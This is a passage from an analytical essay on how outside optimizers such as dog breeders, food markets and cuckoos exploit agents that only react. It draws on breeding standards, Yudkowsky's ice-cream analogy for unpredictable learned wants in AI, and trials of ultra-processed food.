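The ranking was the same for pugs and English bulldogs, and among people who owned purebred flat-faced dogs. The sample was 91% female, and a fifth of respondents worked with animals. Everyone saw the less extreme dog first and answered questions about health and ethical breeding alongside those about looks. These factors may have exaggerated the gap, but they seem unlikely to have hidden a strong preference for the flattest face.

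Buyers choose only among the dogs that breeders offer, and breeders also try to please show judges. Youens and colleagues quote British breed standards that specify a short, broad muzzle for the English bulldog and a tightly curled tail, which is linked with spinal disease, for the pug. All these standards also include warnings against exaggerations that harm the dog. A breeder who selects for what wins at shows is optimizing for the judges' taste, which is only loosely connected to what the public finds lovable. An outside optimizer can therefore push a trait past the point where most people like it best.

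Breeders and judges probably have a richer concept of a dog than anyone else, because they have handled hundreds of dogs and can see details that a typical owner would miss. If a rich concept were enough to protect dogs, we would expect breeders and judges to have been the first to stop harmful breeding. But they also have money and reputation at stake, so their behavior is not a clean test of the effect of knowledge.

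Breathing tests let breeders select for breathing directly, without relying on their judgment of a dog's looks. The UK Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge run a grading scheme that many other countries now use. In *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, 77% of 810 dogs tested for breeding from 2017 to 2022 had no clinically significant signs. Owners may have brought in their healthier dogs, and the figure combines several breeds, so it doesn't show that the scheme has improved anything.

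### Ice cream and bear fat

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that markets routinely search for superstimuli. A chocolate bar combines sugar, fat and salt in a concentration our ancestors never encountered. Companies that sell something slightly more tempting take customers from those that don't, so the market supplies as much temptation as people will buy. His most extreme example was people who had died after playing online games for days without rest.

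Markets can make products more tempting without anyone intending it. One reader of *The Rise of Hyperpalatability*, an informal essay on LessWrong, wanted a grocery shop that sold nothing tempting, but thought the owner would always be tempted to widen the selection slightly. The reader remembered the same thing happening with meal-replacement drinks, whose first makers tried to follow nutritional recommendations, while later ones competed by making theirs slightly sweeter.

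Yudkowsky also uses food to argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will end up wanting. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares imagine aliens who study human evolution and learn that people need energy and salt. The aliens might predict that people's favourite food would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people mass-produce ice cream instead.

Quintin Pope, who worked on shard theory with Alex Turner, objected that people's taste for ice cream comes from ordinary learning within one lifetime. A person eats some, the brain's reward system responds, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. Pope argued that developers can prevent the equivalent in an AI by not rewarding it for bad actions. A critic replied that developers choose the mechanism that assigns rewards, not each reward, and that a deployed AI will encounter things its developers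 never thought of.

Pope's account makes the market more important for an agent that only reacts. Someone who had never tasted ice cream would not crave it in particular, so the craving begins when somebody gives them some. The company that finds the recipe also supplies the experience that trains the taste. Pope's remedy is to control what the learner gets rewarded for, but customers have only limited control over that.

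In November 2025, a blogger at a writing residency in California tested the aliens' prediction by serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt. About ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both the top score. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. The tasters were curious enough to try bear fat, and they compared it with ice cream from memory, so the result shows little more than that some people like bear fat.

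Yudkowsky answered that if bear fat were really that good, somebody would be selling it. Other readers pointed out, probably correctly, that bears are very hard to farm. Companies look for the most profitable food, and profit depends on the cost of ingredients as well as on taste. The food people would find tastiest may therefore be one that no company can make cheaply, in which case people will never try it.

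Yudkowsky has also remarked that people want their ice cream cold, which doesn't match anything obvious in their ancestors' lives. One reader suggested that people have some defence against food that is too sweet, and that cold and fizz bypass it. Melted ice cream and warm cola do taste far sweeter. If the reader is right, food makers found a way to bypass this defence without knowing it existed. Another reader thought the cold might simply distract people from the sweetness, and neither reader offered any evidence.

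### Trials of ultra-processed food

The best evidence that modern food changes how much people eat comes from a trial that Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They were given ultra-processed meals, made largely from industrial ingredients, for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two, in random order. Both menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed one.

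The participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, but they ate them faster, and the meals' solid food contained more calories per gram. This fits the idea that markets find whatever makes people consume more, since a company can select recipes by sales without knowing why they sell. It is weak evidence that markets do this by finding food people enjoy more.

Later trials found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. In a 2024 trial in Tokyo, nine overweight or obese people ate about 800 kilocalories a day more during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week without it, and they chewed less. In a 2025 British trial, 55 adults ate each kind of food at home for eight weeks, with both diets designed to follow national guidelines on healthy eating. They lost weight on both, about 2% of body weight on the minimally processed diet and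 1% on the ultra-processed one. Manufacturers can evidently process food heavily without making people gain weight if they work to a different standard, such as these guidelines.

### Resistance, learning and law

Plenty of people live among cheap, tempting food and eat sensibly, and their tastes can change. A commenter on *The Rise of Hyperpalatability* reported that, after a few months without such food, four people preferred healthy meals and felt awful when they ate the tempting food again. A reader of the bear-fat story recommended eating far too much sugar on purpose and noticing how sick it feels. These are anecdotes from people with an unusual interest in their own diets, but the mechanism is plausible because people feel at least some of the harm from what they eat.

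When an agent cares for somebody else, it often doesn't feel the harm that would tell it something is wrong. The owner of a French bulldog doesn't feel the dog's breathlessness and may think the snoring is charming. Reed warblers never find out what happened to their eggs. Experience can therefore correct a taste for sugar much more easily than it can correct misdirected care.

Some remedies don't depend on customers learning anything. Britain introduced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2018, and the average sugar content of the drinks it covers fell by more than 40% between 2015 and 2019. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the levy, often using sweeteners to keep the drinks sweet. The levy changed what was profitable for companies to search for without changing people's taste for sweetness. Drugs such as Ozempic instead reduce the appetite that companies are trying to trigger.

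### Why richness is hard to isolate

With cuckoos, the strength of the search and the richness of the concept depend on each other. The hosts that recognize chicks best also face the best mimics, because each has shaped the other. Comparing host species therefore wouldn't show how much a richer concept helps, whether the hosts that had one raised more cuckoos or fewer. The warblers at Wicken Fen avoid part of this problem, since the same population faced fewer cuckoos over time. But the warblers changed how readily they rejected eggs, and they may have recognized strange ones just as well as before.

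Dog buyers all know roughly what a dog is, so we can't compare them with buyers who have a poor concept of one. People who know more about nutrition may eat better, but they may also have more money and more time to cook, so their knowledge may not be the reason.

These cases are also well known because the search succeeded. A parasite whose chicks every host threw out would have died out, and snacks that nobody bought are mostly forgotten. Cuckoos, pugs and soft drinks show that an outside optimizer can exploit agents that only react, including agents with rich concepts, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts fail.
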